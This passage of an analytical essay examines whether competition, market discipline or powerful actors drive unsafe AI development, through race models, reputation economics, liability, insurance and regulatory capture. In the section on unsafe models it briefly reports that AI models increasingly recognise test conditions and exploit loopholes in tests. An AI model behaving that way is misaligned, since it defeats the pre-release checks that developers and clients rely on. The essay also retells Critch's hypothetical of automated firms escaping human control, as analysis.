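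A shared loss can encourage caution if one person's care helps prevent it. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) applied the same imitation rule to AI researchers deciding whether to follow an ethical norm. If too few members of a group comply, everyone in the group may lose part of their wealth. Suppose a group of four needs three members to comply, complying costs each of them 10% of their wealth, and failure costs everyone 90%. A researcher who sees two others comply keeps 90% by joining them and 10% by refusing. LaCroix and Mohseni found that compliance does best in small groups where it costs little and people think failure is likely to hurt them. In the race between two developers, by contrast, a careful developer can't prevent its rival's disaster.

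Neither model includes harm to outsiders. To add it to the race, suppose that each unsafe developer that has a disaster also does 1,000 of harm to outsiders per round, which adds up to nearly seven times the prize over the whole race. Two safe developers still earn 51 each and harm nobody. Two unsafe ones earn 77 × (1 − *p*) each, but each also does an average of 1,000 × *p* of harm to outsiders. For developers and outsiders together, safety is now better when *p* exceeds about 0.024.

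The developers' own payoffs have not changed, so imitation still favours unsafe work until *p* reaches 0.78. The range in which imitation leads to the wrong result now starts at 0.024 instead of 0.34, so it covers most of the innovation zone. At a *p* of 0.1, when both developers skip safety work, each gains 18.3 a round and outsiders lose 100 for each developer.

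## The case that competition preserves its own rules

In the race model, the first developer to finish wins the prize every time, no matter how many earlier races ended in disaster. Real competitors can change their rules, so the third step of the pessimistic claim has to explain why they so often don't. Winners may lobby to keep the rules, but rules can also survive when everyone dislikes them and nobody defends them, because people sustain them through ordinary decisions about what to fund, whom to copy, what to promise and what to expect.

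### Money for the winners

Investors have to judge companies by something they can measure, such as sales or growth. The company that does best on the current measure gets the most money and spends it on doing even better. An investor who thinks the measure is poor may still use it, because other investors will set the share price by it.

Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the announced range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Investors bought the shares although Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s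 S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). They may have cared about the danger and bought anyway, because an investor who stays away on principle changes little when somebody else buys the shares.

Much of the money in AI goes into long contracts. By October, Anthropic had promised to buy at least $475 billion of computing power from cloud companies. It owed much of that however little its customers used, while those customers could often cut back or leave at short notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, quotes the company's conclusion: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Further commitments brought the computing bill to $895 billion by early November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026).

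A developer with fixed computing bills pays for every week it holds back a model for more tests. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) applies this to the whole industry, citing a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, which developers can earn back only by outpacing their competitors.

The pressure has limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the sale, so it could afford some delay. He also expects its founders to keep control, so impatient shareholders could not outvote them. And if customers start to demand careful testing, a company with large bills has a strong reason to provide it.

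### Copying the form of success

Organisations can keep a practice without knowing whether it works. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) gave three reasons why organisations in the same field become alike. Sometimes the law or a powerful partner demands a certain structure. Managers with the same professional training also tend to bring the same ideas. And when nobody is sure what works, organisations copy others that seem successful or respectable.

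In one of their examples, an American public television station reorganised itself into divisions, like a large corporation. Its executives doubted that this would make the station more efficient, and some services were now duplicated across divisions. But the executives thought the new structure would impress the companies they dealt with.

In the race model, a developer copies a rival that earns more, but the television station copied a structure for the approval it would bring. Copying for approval can spread a practice even if it has never made anyone more productive. Once every station has the same structure, it is also hard to find out whether a different structure would work better.

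Good practices can spread in the same way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, though he also calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real". A rival that only wants approval could publish a safety framework much like Anthropic's and hire hardly anyone to carry it out.

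### Promises tied to rivals

Suppose five AI developers would like to test their new models for 8, 7, 6, 5 and 2 weeks. Each promises to test for as long as it prefers, unless a rival tests for less time, in which case it will match the rival. All five end up testing for two weeks, although four of them wanted at least five weeks.

If the least careful developer goes out of business, the next least careful one sets the standard, and the remaining developers all increase to five weeks. Persuading the most careful developer to prefer ten weeks does not change that standard.

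Mowshowitz finds a similar condition in Anthropic's plans. As he reads the prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow down development only if the rest of the industry does too. This isn't necessarily careless, since a developer that slows down alone may fall behind without making anyone else safer. Conditional promises can also maintain a standard. If each developer promises eight weeks on the condition that all the others do too, and they can check on each other, nobody can gain by secretly breaking the promise. But this requires even the least careful developer to sign, which is difficult to achieve.

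### Expecting a race

Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both are careful and 6 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 8 and the careful one earns 2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Unlike the used-car dealers, neither developer gains by rushing while the other is careful, so each would be willing to take its time if the other did.

They may still race. If a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*, it can expect these payoffs:

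careful: 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q

rushing: 8q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 2q

Being careful is better only if *q* is above two thirds. A developer that puts *q* at 60% will rush, and its rival will then feel justified in having rushed too. A credible reassurance would end this race, but it would only tempt the used-car dealers to cheat.

Leaders in politics and business often encourage people to expect a race. Mills quotes President Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If those states think the same way about America, each side's fear gives the other a reason to hurry. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such rivals are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because both can lead to the same race.

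Expectations can also fulfil themselves in the labour market. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". A hospital that expects AI to read its X-rays in ten years has less reason to train radiologists now. By then, it may have too few radiologists and have to rely on AI, even if the AI is worse than it had hoped.

### Processes that need nobody in particular

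The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls processes of this kind robust agent-agnostic processes (*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, 2021). They tend to continue no matter who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can walk in front. Critch adds that it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

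His main example is a story about the future, told in three versions that all end the same way. In the first, companies start using software that manages their staff, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other faster and faster until people can no longer control them, and they eventually use up the land, water and air that people need to survive. In the second, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In the third, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with strict regulations have to loosen them or lose importance.

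Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop, like a thermostat. Any company that slows down loses ground to faster ones, so replacing its managers with more careful people would change little. He therefore recommends both reducing the pressure and making each company or AI system care more about people.

The stories show how such a process could work, but they aren't evidence that it will, because Critch chose the endings. The restaurant example is also less worrying than it seems, because the walkers want to get there. The owners of the automated companies presumably want to keep breathing, and they would be rich enough to pay for clean air. Critch would need to show that even a modest expense like this would make a company lose its place in the market. He thinks the problem can be solved, and he points out that some of these processes are good. For example, he supports a proposed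 market where regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

### From the economy to the state and back

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies in a harmful market can influence both the state, which might be expected to correct the market, and public opinion, which might be expected to correct the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent money for decades to shape government policy and people's attitudes to smoking. A company that saves money by replacing workers with AI could similarly spend some of the savings to win support for more AI, which would bring in more money.

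Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI companies to support everyone who has lost work. People can still pay their rent, but the state now controls their income and no longer needs their labour or taxes, which have historically given it a reason to listen to them. They think that changes like these could reinforce each other until people permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state.

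Tobacco companies eventually lost much of their influence, when public opinion and the law turned against smoking. *Gradual Disempowerment* responds to such cases by arguing that every economy and government so far has depended on people to run it, and that this limited the harm. If AI removes that dependence, past recoveries are a poor guide. But AI has not yet removed it, so history can't confirm or refute the argument.

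### When conduct changes what pays

Harmful conduct can also undermine the conditions that made it profitable. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) modelled this with shared resources in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*. In the classic example of a shared pasture, overgrazing is profitable while there is plenty of grass, but it depletes the grass, and different conduct may then be profitable.

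Let *x* be the share of herders who show restraint, and *n* the condition of the pasture, from 0 (bare) to 1 (lush). The model has two equations:

ε × dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (r₁ − r₂)

dn/dt = n(1 − n) × (θx − (1 − x))

In the first equation, dx/dt is the rate at which the share of restrained herders changes. A restrained herder earns r₁ and an overgrazer earns r₂, so restraint spreads when r₁ is higher. The factor x(1 − x) is largest when the herders are evenly divided, and zero when they all behave alike and have no one different to copy. The smaller ε is, the faster herders change their behavior relative to how fast the pasture changes.

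In the second equation, dn/dt is how fast the pasture's condition changes. Restrained herders improve it and overgrazers, whose share is 1 − x, damage it. θ is the ratio of the improvement one restrained herder makes to the damage one overgrazer does. The factor n(1 − n) keeps the pasture's condition between 0 and 1.

We can trace a path using Weitz and colleagues' simplest example. On a lush pasture, the herders are in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. On a bare one, the two strategies swap payoffs, so restraint always earns more. This swap is a mathematical convenience, since real herders would be unlikely to earn 5 on bare ground. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two cases, and r₁ − r₂ is (1 + x)(1 − 2n). Restraint therefore earns more when *n* is below 0.5 and less when it is above.

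Suppose θ is 2, ε is 0.1, 70% of herders are restrained and the pasture is at 0.3. The first equation gives 0.1 × dx/dt = 0.7 × 0.3 × 1.7 × 0.4, so dx/dt is about 1.43. The second gives dn/dt = 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.4 − 0.3), or about 0.23. Both are positive, so restraint spreads and the grass recovers. The path then passes through these points:

| Point on the path | Restrained herders | Pasture | What happens next |
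|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 0.30 | Restraint spreads and the grass recovers |
| Most restraint | 95% | 0.50 | Overgrazing starts to pay more |
| Best pasture | 33% | 0.73 | Overgrazers do more damage than the others repair |
| Least restraint | 1% | 0.50 | Restraint starts to pay more |
| Worst pasture | 33% | 0.27 | Enough herders are restrained for the grass to recover |

After the last point, the path returns to the start and repeats itself for ever.

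The outcome depends on whether overgrazing or restraint is better for a herder on a bare pasture. Weitz and colleagues varied this while keeping overgrazing better on a lush one. If overgrazing does better on bare ground too, everyone ends up overgrazing and the pasture stays bare. The same happens if restraint does better there only when most others are restrained, even if nearly everyone is restrained at first. The grass recovers, overgrazing does better again, and restraint doesn't come back. But if restraint does better on bare ground whatever the others do, the herders either cycle between restraint and overgrazing or settle into a stable mixture of the two, with the pasture in middling condition.

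In this model, herders can avoid lasting ruin only if one who shows restraint while the others overgraze a bare pasture earns more than they do. Weitz and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding unilateral restraint when conditions are bad, though this does not always work.

The used-car dealers could follow either course, with buyers' trust in place of the grass. While buyers are trusting, hiding faults pays. If buyers who have been cheated start bringing a mechanic, honest dealers win the sales, trust returns, and hiding faults pays again. But if suspicious buyers offer a low price for every car, honest dealers get no reward and dealers keep hiding faults.

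In Weitz and colleagues' model, how quickly the herders change relative to the pasture affects the path but not the kind of outcome. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, studied a wider range of environments, including some with tipping points, and found that the kind of outcome can also depend on speed and on the rewards for being the first to change or for following others. If the same holds for laws, one that takes years to respond to a new practice could have a different result from one that responds within months, even if both impose the same penalty.

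## The case that markets punish deception and haste

Buyers who find out that a used-car dealer cheated them can go elsewhere, warn their friends or sue. Defenders of markets think this usually makes dishonesty unprofitable. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole list Montesquieu and David Hume among the eighteenth-century thinkers who believed that markets create trust between people with no other connection.

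### What a good name is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981) argue in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that a seller may keep his promises even if no court enforces them and he places no value on honesty. He will do so when the future profits he would lose by cheating are worth more to him today than the one-time gain.

Suppose customers' trust earns a jeweller $2,000 a year more than he could make in any other trade. If he sold plated metal as gold, he would gain $15,000 once and lose that extra income forever. Whether he would come out ahead depends on his discount rate, which measures his impatience. Someone who values $100 now the same as $110 in a year has a discount rate of 10%. A permanent income is worth the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, so at 10% the jeweller's reputation is worth $20,000 and he stays honest. At 20% it is worth only $10,000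 and he cheats. The break-even rate is about 13%.

| The jeweller's situation | What he loses by cheating | Does he cheat for $15,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate of 10% | $20,000 | No |
| Discount rate of 20% | $10,000 | Yes |
| 20%, but the extra income grows by 10% a year | $20,000 | No |
| 10%, with a 10% chance each year of going out of business anyway | $9,000 | Yes |
| 10%, but customers take five years to find out | $12,400 | Yes |
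| 10%, but there is only an even chance that they ever find out | $10,000 | Yes |

Klein and Leffler note that firms expecting growth need less extra profit to keep them honest. Fear of bankruptcy makes firms less honest, so fierce competition can weaken the discipline that defenders of markets rely on.

Klein and Leffler also found that reputation doesn't keep a seller honest at a price that only just covers his costs. He has no extra profit to lose, so he cheats. Customers who understand this won't believe a promise of high quality at that price. They have to pay more to get it, and Klein and Leffler compare the difference to "protection money". Adam Smith had already noticed that goldsmiths earned more than other workers of equal skill, because people trusted them with precious metals.

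The extra profit attracts new sellers, who can't win customers by charging less, because a low price makes customers suspicious. They compete instead by spending money on things that would be worthless if customers left, such as advertising, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit the shop. This spending works like a deposit that the seller forfeits by cheating. An AI developer's spending on its brand, or on training models that only it can sell, could serve the same purpose.

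The argument holds only if customers know which seller cheated them and tell each other. It also fails if everyone knows when the seller will stop trading. The jeweller would cheat on his last day, so customers wouldn't pay extra that day. He would then have nothing to lose by cheating the day before, and so on back to the beginning. An uncertain end date weakens the argument much less. The race models with a single prize resemble the case of a known last day, because a developer that expects the winner to take everything has little future trade to protect. A developer that expects to sell AI models for decades has more to protect, as the jeweller does when he expects to stay in business.

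### What a scandal costs

Share prices roughly show how much companies lose when their misconduct becomes public. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied British cases from 2001 to 2011. In those years, regulators announced a case only after finishing it, and published the fine at the same time. Any fall in the company's value beyond the fine and compensation is therefore a fairly clean measure of how much investors expected the reputational damage to cost.

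That damage was nearly nine times the fine on average, but it appeared only when the company had wronged its customers or investors. When the victims were outsiders, as in money laundering cases, share prices did not react to the announcement. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) similarly found that companies that broke environmental laws lost value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them.

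Reputation therefore seems to protect people who trade with a company much better than it protects people who don't. Both studies cover only companies that the authorities caught, so they can't show how many others cheated without losing their reputations.

### Who pays for an unsafe model

Many people use AI through companies that didn't develop it. A travel agency, for example, might rent a language model to answer its customers' questions. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the customers blame the agency. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement with one AI provider and several competing client firms. Accidents cost the clients money, through fines or lost reputation. The provider doesn't bear these costs directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

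The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each client over the fee. Clients can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

Competition makes the clients spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Suppose five firms sell products that are halfway between unrelated and identical. By Tsoy's formulas, for every $7 of profit that one firm gains from a safer chatbot, the other four lose $4 between them. The firm considers its own $7 gain when deciding how much to spend on safety, although the industry gains only $3.

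The provider's spending depends on how many clients it has, because it does the work once and they all benefit. Suppose a safety improvement costs the provider $50,000 and saves each client $10,000, and the provider can recover half of that saving through higher fees. With 20 clients it earns $100,000 and makes the improvement. With eight it would earn only $40,000, so it doesn't make the improvement, even though the clients would have saved $80,000 in total. Tsoy finds that providers may underinvest for this reason. The clients would be willing to pay for the improvement together, but each bargains separately.

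Even in this model, more competition can reduce safety. The provider spends more when it has more clients, but it can spend less when the clients' products become more alike. When there are only a few clients, adding another can make everyone's chatbots less safe, because each firm sells less and has less to gain from preventing accidents.

Tsoy also sketches a version with several providers. As long as clients can't switch between them too easily, competition lowers fees but leaves safety spending unchanged. This result is more hopeful than those of the race models, but no provider in Tsoy's model can gain by releasing first, so the result has little bearing on haste.

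The model covers smaller errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes. Its main measure of welfare also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, although Tsoy adds this in an appendix. Harm to outsiders counts only if it costs a client money.

The clients in the model can also see how much safety work the provider has done, which would be difficult for real clients. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder, because AI models more often recognise test conditions and exploit loopholes in the tests. If developers can't be sure how safe their own models are, a client such as a travel agency is unlikely to be able to find out.

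### Owners who can't afford their principles

Rivals can also put pressure on an owner who wants to behave well. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) argues that people often blame greed for conduct that competition explains. Its examples are child labour, bribery, high executive pay, manipulated accounts and the commercial ventures of universities.

Shleifer assumes that owners value ethical conduct and will give up more profit for it when they are richer. A shoe manufacturer may accept a lower profit to avoid employing children. If his rivals employ them and cut their prices, his income falls and he can afford to give up less. Similarly, an importer may start bribing customs officers because his competitors pay bribes smaller than the tariff.

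Some economists expect markets to solve such problems in the long run, since shoppers who object to child labour will pay more for shoes made by adults. Shleifer finds this "not compelling" because most shoppers want cheap shoes now, and a manufacturer who waits for them to change their minds will go out of business first. He thinks moral appeals work better on a company like Nike, whose famous name earns it enough to pay for better conduct. Klein and Leffler's jeweller also needs extra profit to stay honest. The two arguments start from opposite assumptions about whether sellers care about honesty, but both imply that conduct is worst where profits are lowest.

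Shleifer is still optimistic because competition makes societies richer, and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as shoppers and through their governments. He also expects their moral views to improve, with loyalty to one's own group giving way to cooperation with everyone. This may well be true over several generations, but it does little to help people whom a product harms this year. It also depends on the harm never being bad enough to stop the growth.

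### Hidden charges

Honest companies can respond to deceptive rivals by telling customers about the deception. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, showed why this can fail even if advertising is free.

In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to provide. No guest thinks about extras such as parking and telephone calls when booking, but each ends up paying $20 for them, and they cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, because the hotel makes up the other $20 on the extras.

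Now a rival called Transparent offers rooms for $100 with free extras, and warns everybody about the charges at the first hotel. A guest who hears the warning can still book the $80 room and avoid the charges by bringing a mobile phone and taking taxis instead of parking a car. If she counts the inconvenience as a $10 cost, the stay costs her $90, so she has no reason to switch to Transparent. The first hotel loses $20 on her and Transparent gains nothing, so neither has a reason to pay for the advertisement. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The charges stay hidden even though competition has already removed the hotel's profits.

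As more guests learn about the charges, the hotel has to raise the price of the room to cover its losses on them.

| Guests who are unaware of the charges | Price of the room | Cost to an unaware guest | Cost to an aware guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | – |
| 80% | $84 | $104 | $94 |
| 60% | $88 | $108 | $98 |
| 50% | $90 | $110 | $100 |

The unaware guests subsidise the aware ones. When half the guests are unaware, an aware guest pays as much as she would at Transparent. If fewer than half are unaware, the hotels stop hiding the charges and offer rooms for $90 and extras for $10. Enough public education could therefore end the practice, but the hotels won't provide it.

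Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. They expect customers to learn about any particular charge eventually, but also expect firms to invent new ones.

Companies have more reason to expose a rival's hidden dangers than its hidden prices. A driver who learns that a carmaker's brakes often fail can't use this knowledge to get a bargain at other drivers' expense, so she buys another make. A rival with good brakes therefore gains by telling her about the failures, if she believes it. The curse of debiasing is a strong objection to the view that markets punish deception about prices, but a weaker one where customers' own safety is at stake.

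### A profit in every weakness

Akerlof and Shiller argue more broadly in *Phishing for Phools* that sellers will systematically exploit people's ignorance and psychological weaknesses as long as there is profit in it. They call this "phishing", extending the word from internet fraud to any case in which somebody gets people to act in his interest and against their own.

The argument uses the ordinary economics of competition. Suppose people often put off cancelling a gym membership, and none of the gyms in a town takes advantage of this. A gym that made cancelling difficult would earn more than the others, so sooner or later somebody will open one, even if no existing owner becomes less honest. A review published by the Cato Institute describes the book's support for free markets as qualified, since the book relies on government regulation and "heroes" to restrain them.

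But the same reasoning applies to opportunities to protect people. Somebody can make a living inspecting used cars for drivers who fear buying a bad one, and a gym can advertise that members may leave at any time. Akerlof and Shiller's claim is convincing for weaknesses that are profitable to exploit, but it doesn't establish how many are. By Klein and Leffler's condition, exploiting a weakness is unprofitable when the seller would lose more in future trade than he gains. Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example shows that a seller may earn nothing by offering a remedy, even when every seller can see the exploitation.

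### Harm too large to pay for

Courts can punish harm that customers overlook. If every company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would treat its victims' losses as its own. But much harm never leads to a successful claim. If a chatbot's bad advice costs a million people $20 each, they lose $20 million in total, but nobody hires a lawyer to recover $20. A class action, in which one lawsuit covers many victims, can solve this problem where the law makes it practical. Delay is harder to deal with, because at a discount rate of 10%, a $1 million bill due in 30 years counts for only about $57,000 today, and the company may no longer exist by then.

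A company also can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if its assets wouldn't cover the harm it might cause. Suppose an AI developer has assets of $10 billion and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $200 billion of damage. A $300 million safety measure that halved that chance would be worth the money, because it would prevent $1 billion of damage on average. But the developer can lose only its own $10 billion, so the measure would save it just $50 million on average, and it would be better off without the measure.

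The largest developers have more to lose, but much of a company's market value depends on hopes for future sales, which might disappear in the same disaster.

Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that compulsory insurance could help. If the developer in the example had to insure itself for the full $200 billion, a fair premium would be $2 billion. The safety measure would cut the premium to $1 billion, so the developer would save $700 million after paying for the measure.

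This works only if the insurer can check that the developer has taken the measure. If it can't, the premium stays the same, and the developer has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because the insurer will pay for the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can limit it with inspections, policy conditions and prices that reflect each customer's risk. But Trout acknowledges that critics have found insurers underpricing risks to win customers, or encouraging companies to complete checklists instead of reducing danger.

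Competition can therefore lower standards among insurers too. Trout favours a law requiring the main AI developers to insure against catastrophes with a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. He doesn't expect this arrangement to arise without government intervention. He sees much less need for insurance against ordinary product accidents, because market forces already give companies a reason to prevent them.

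In Tsoy's model, safety doesn't depend on how the law divides a given liability between an AI provider and its clients, because the provider passes its share on through higher fees. This result assumes that both can pay. If the travel agency would go bankrupt after one serious accident and its provider would not, holding the provider responsible should make a difference.

### Where each side is right

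Markets punish deception and haste when sellers expect to stay in business and earn enough to make their reputation worth keeping, and when customers soon notice a bad product and know whom to blame. The market for language models that write code comes close to meeting these conditions. Programmers may find a model's mistakes within days and can switch to another. A developer that releases such a model before it works properly will probably lose more than it gains.

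Markets fail to punish deception and haste when customers can't recognise the harm, when it falls on somebody else, or when the seller has little future business to lose. A chatbot that flatters its users may leave them satisfied even if they make worse decisions because of it. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients harmed are not the developer's customers. A court could still make the developer pay, but the hospital would have to prove which model the criminal used and that the developer was at fault.

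A single early release can involve both kinds of harm. A developer in a hurry has to choose which tests to skip. Its customers will notice if it skips tests for everyday mistakes, but they are much less likely to notice if it skips tests for rare disasters or for ways to harm outsiders. Market pressure alone would therefore lead it to keep the first kind of test and drop the second, and it could still keep an excellent reputation.

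## The case that powerful actors choose the rules

In the early 1930s, a truck in Texas or Louisiana could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more. Trucks that went from station to station could take freight from the railways, and the railways helped set the limits that truckers had to compete under.

People who attribute harmful competition to powerful actors think that talk of impersonal forces hides decisions like this one. They can accept that rivals copy whatever pays, and that some rules persist through habit and expectation without anyone defending them. But they want to know who decided what pays, who profits from it and who could have decided otherwise.

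### Why a few companies can outlobby millions

A change in the law benefits people who did nothing to bring it about, so everyone is tempted to leave the work to others. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that small groups can often overcome this temptation but large ones seldom can.

Suppose a tariff would bring four steelmakers $60 million in total, of which the largest would get $30 million, and a campaign for the tariff costs $20 million. The largest steelmaker could pay for the whole campaign and still gain $10 million. In Olson's terms, a member has reason to act alone when

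member's share of the group's gain > cost of acting / group's gain

which here is 30/60 > 20/60. Suppose the tariff also costs 100 million shoppers $1 each. Together they lose $100 million, far more than the steelmakers gain, but no shopper has a reason to spend more than $1 on stopping it. Large groups usually need compulsion, or some separate reward for joining, before they act at all.

The other three steelmakers get half of the gain without contributing, which Olson described as the small exploiting the great. He also explained why rivals lobby together. In the market, each firm would like its rivals to disappear, because they take sales from it. But a firm loses nothing when its rivals get the same tax cut, so it welcomes them as political allies. The few frontier AI developers should therefore find it easy to organise, as long as they want the same law.

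### What industries ask for

Stigler (1971) wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry." He meant that industries seek out regulation and get it designed mainly for their own benefit, in return for giving political parties votes and money. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to support a more compliant successor, while most of the voters he protected never notice.

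Industries often prefer protection from competitors to cash from the government. In Stigler's example, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. A subsidy of half that amount might have pleased the existing refiners just as much, but they would have had to share it with every newcomer. He therefore expected powerful industries to seek control over who may enter the market. When he wrote, for example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

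Stigler's evidence was weaker than his claim. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railway journeys were too long for trucks to compete. These three factors explained about half of the differences between states in weight limits for four-wheel trucks. But when he tried to predict the timing of states' first licensing laws for eleven occupations, more than half of his estimates were too uncertain to support a conclusion. A later assessment in ProMarket finds that Stigler "overclaims". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a more moderate version from the economist Sam Peltzman. He thinks that even rules which improve health or safety can favour large firms, because a big drug company can afford the required trials more easily than a small one.

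Stigler also recognised that organised opponents can hinder a group seeking favourable rules. States with a lot of livestock began licensing veterinarians later than others. Licensing tends to raise fees, and the livestock farmers who would have paid them were a well-defined group with a reason to object.

### Spending to undo a reform

Powerful people who lose an official advantage can try to make up for it by spending money. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models a contest between a small elite and a large number of citizens. Political institutions give each side some formal power. The elite can add to its power by spending on lobbying, bribery or armed force, and whichever side is stronger chooses the economic rules.

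Suppose the elite consists of ten landowners, and every $1 million they spend buys one unit of power. The citizens' strength varies unpredictably from year to year, depending on how well they organise. Under a dictatorship, each landowner spends $5 million, and the resulting 50 units are enough for the elite to win in three years out of four. A reform then gives citizens the vote, which is worth 20 units to them. Each landowner responds by spending $7 million. The elite now has 70 units, 20 of which only cancel out the vote, so it still wins in three years out of four.

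The landowners end up with exactly the old odds of winning because each spends until another dollar would bring him only a dollar's worth of improvement in those odds. The vote doesn't change what winning is worth, so they stop spending at the same lead as before. This result depends on money being as effective in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If it is less effective, the landowners win less often after the reform.

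Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained the vote, but landowners used intimidation, violence and new voting restrictions to take it away. They also kept wages low by making it hard for workers to leave. More effective reforms came almost a hundred years later. In England, by contrast, the revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament and also abolished trading monopolies, so the old elite had less power and less to gain from recovering it.

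In the model, a partial reform can backfire. If democracy becomes somewhat more favourable to citizens, the elite has more to fear from it, so it spends more to end it and succeeds more often. A large enough reform makes the elite give up trying to end democracy.

### Talking a race into existence

Influential people can also change the payoffs others expect. In the stag hunt between two AI developers, each preferred to be careful if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. A speech that lowers this estimate from 70% to 60% could start a race that neither wanted.

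In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of describing AI development as a race and of an actual race. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based partly on joint research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, names some of the people who promoted the idea of a race with China and what they stood to gain. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The head of Scale AI warned Congress about Chinese spending,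 and his company won a $249 million defence contract.

They may have believed what they said, as Transformer concedes for at least some of them. Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, but China's main plan for AI doesn't mention it and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Transformer also reports one sign that the rhetoric has effects abroad. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant pointed to the first line of the US government's new AI plan, which declares a race for global dominance, and said it had made life harder for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it fits the feedback we would expect from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning.

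### "If we did not, someone else would"

People in a race often say that it would go on without them, and sometimes they are right. Suppose a developer's model does $10 million of harm a year. If the developer withdrew and 90% of its customers switched to rival models that were just as harmful, withdrawing would prevent only $1 million of harm a year. If the rival models were 20% more harmful, the yearly harm would rise to $10.8 million.

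The excuse is most believable where replacements are plentiful. A warehouse can replace a packer within a day, but few companies can replace a frontier developer. Olson emphasised that one member's decision can noticeably change the outcome in a small group. If the leading developer holds back a dangerous model for three months and its nearest rival is two months behind, everyone else gets two more months to prepare, even though someone still releases such a model. The calculation also leaves out the leader's effect on other developers. If its presence makes them hurry, withdrawing prevents more harm than one would estimate from the customers it loses.

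The excuse can also be true without removing responsibility. Suppose a thief takes an unlocked car that somebody else would certainly have stolen by midnight. The thief still owes the owner a car. If the excuse cleared him, it would clear the next thief too, and nobody would be to blame for the theft.

The excuse can affect whether someone ought to take part. A person who joins a harmful industry to make it less harmful has a good defence if she succeeds. But she has to behave better than whoever would have taken her place, including in the rules she asks the government for. A company that lobbies for the same rules as its rivals can't use this defence for its lobbying.

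### New leaders, same payoffs

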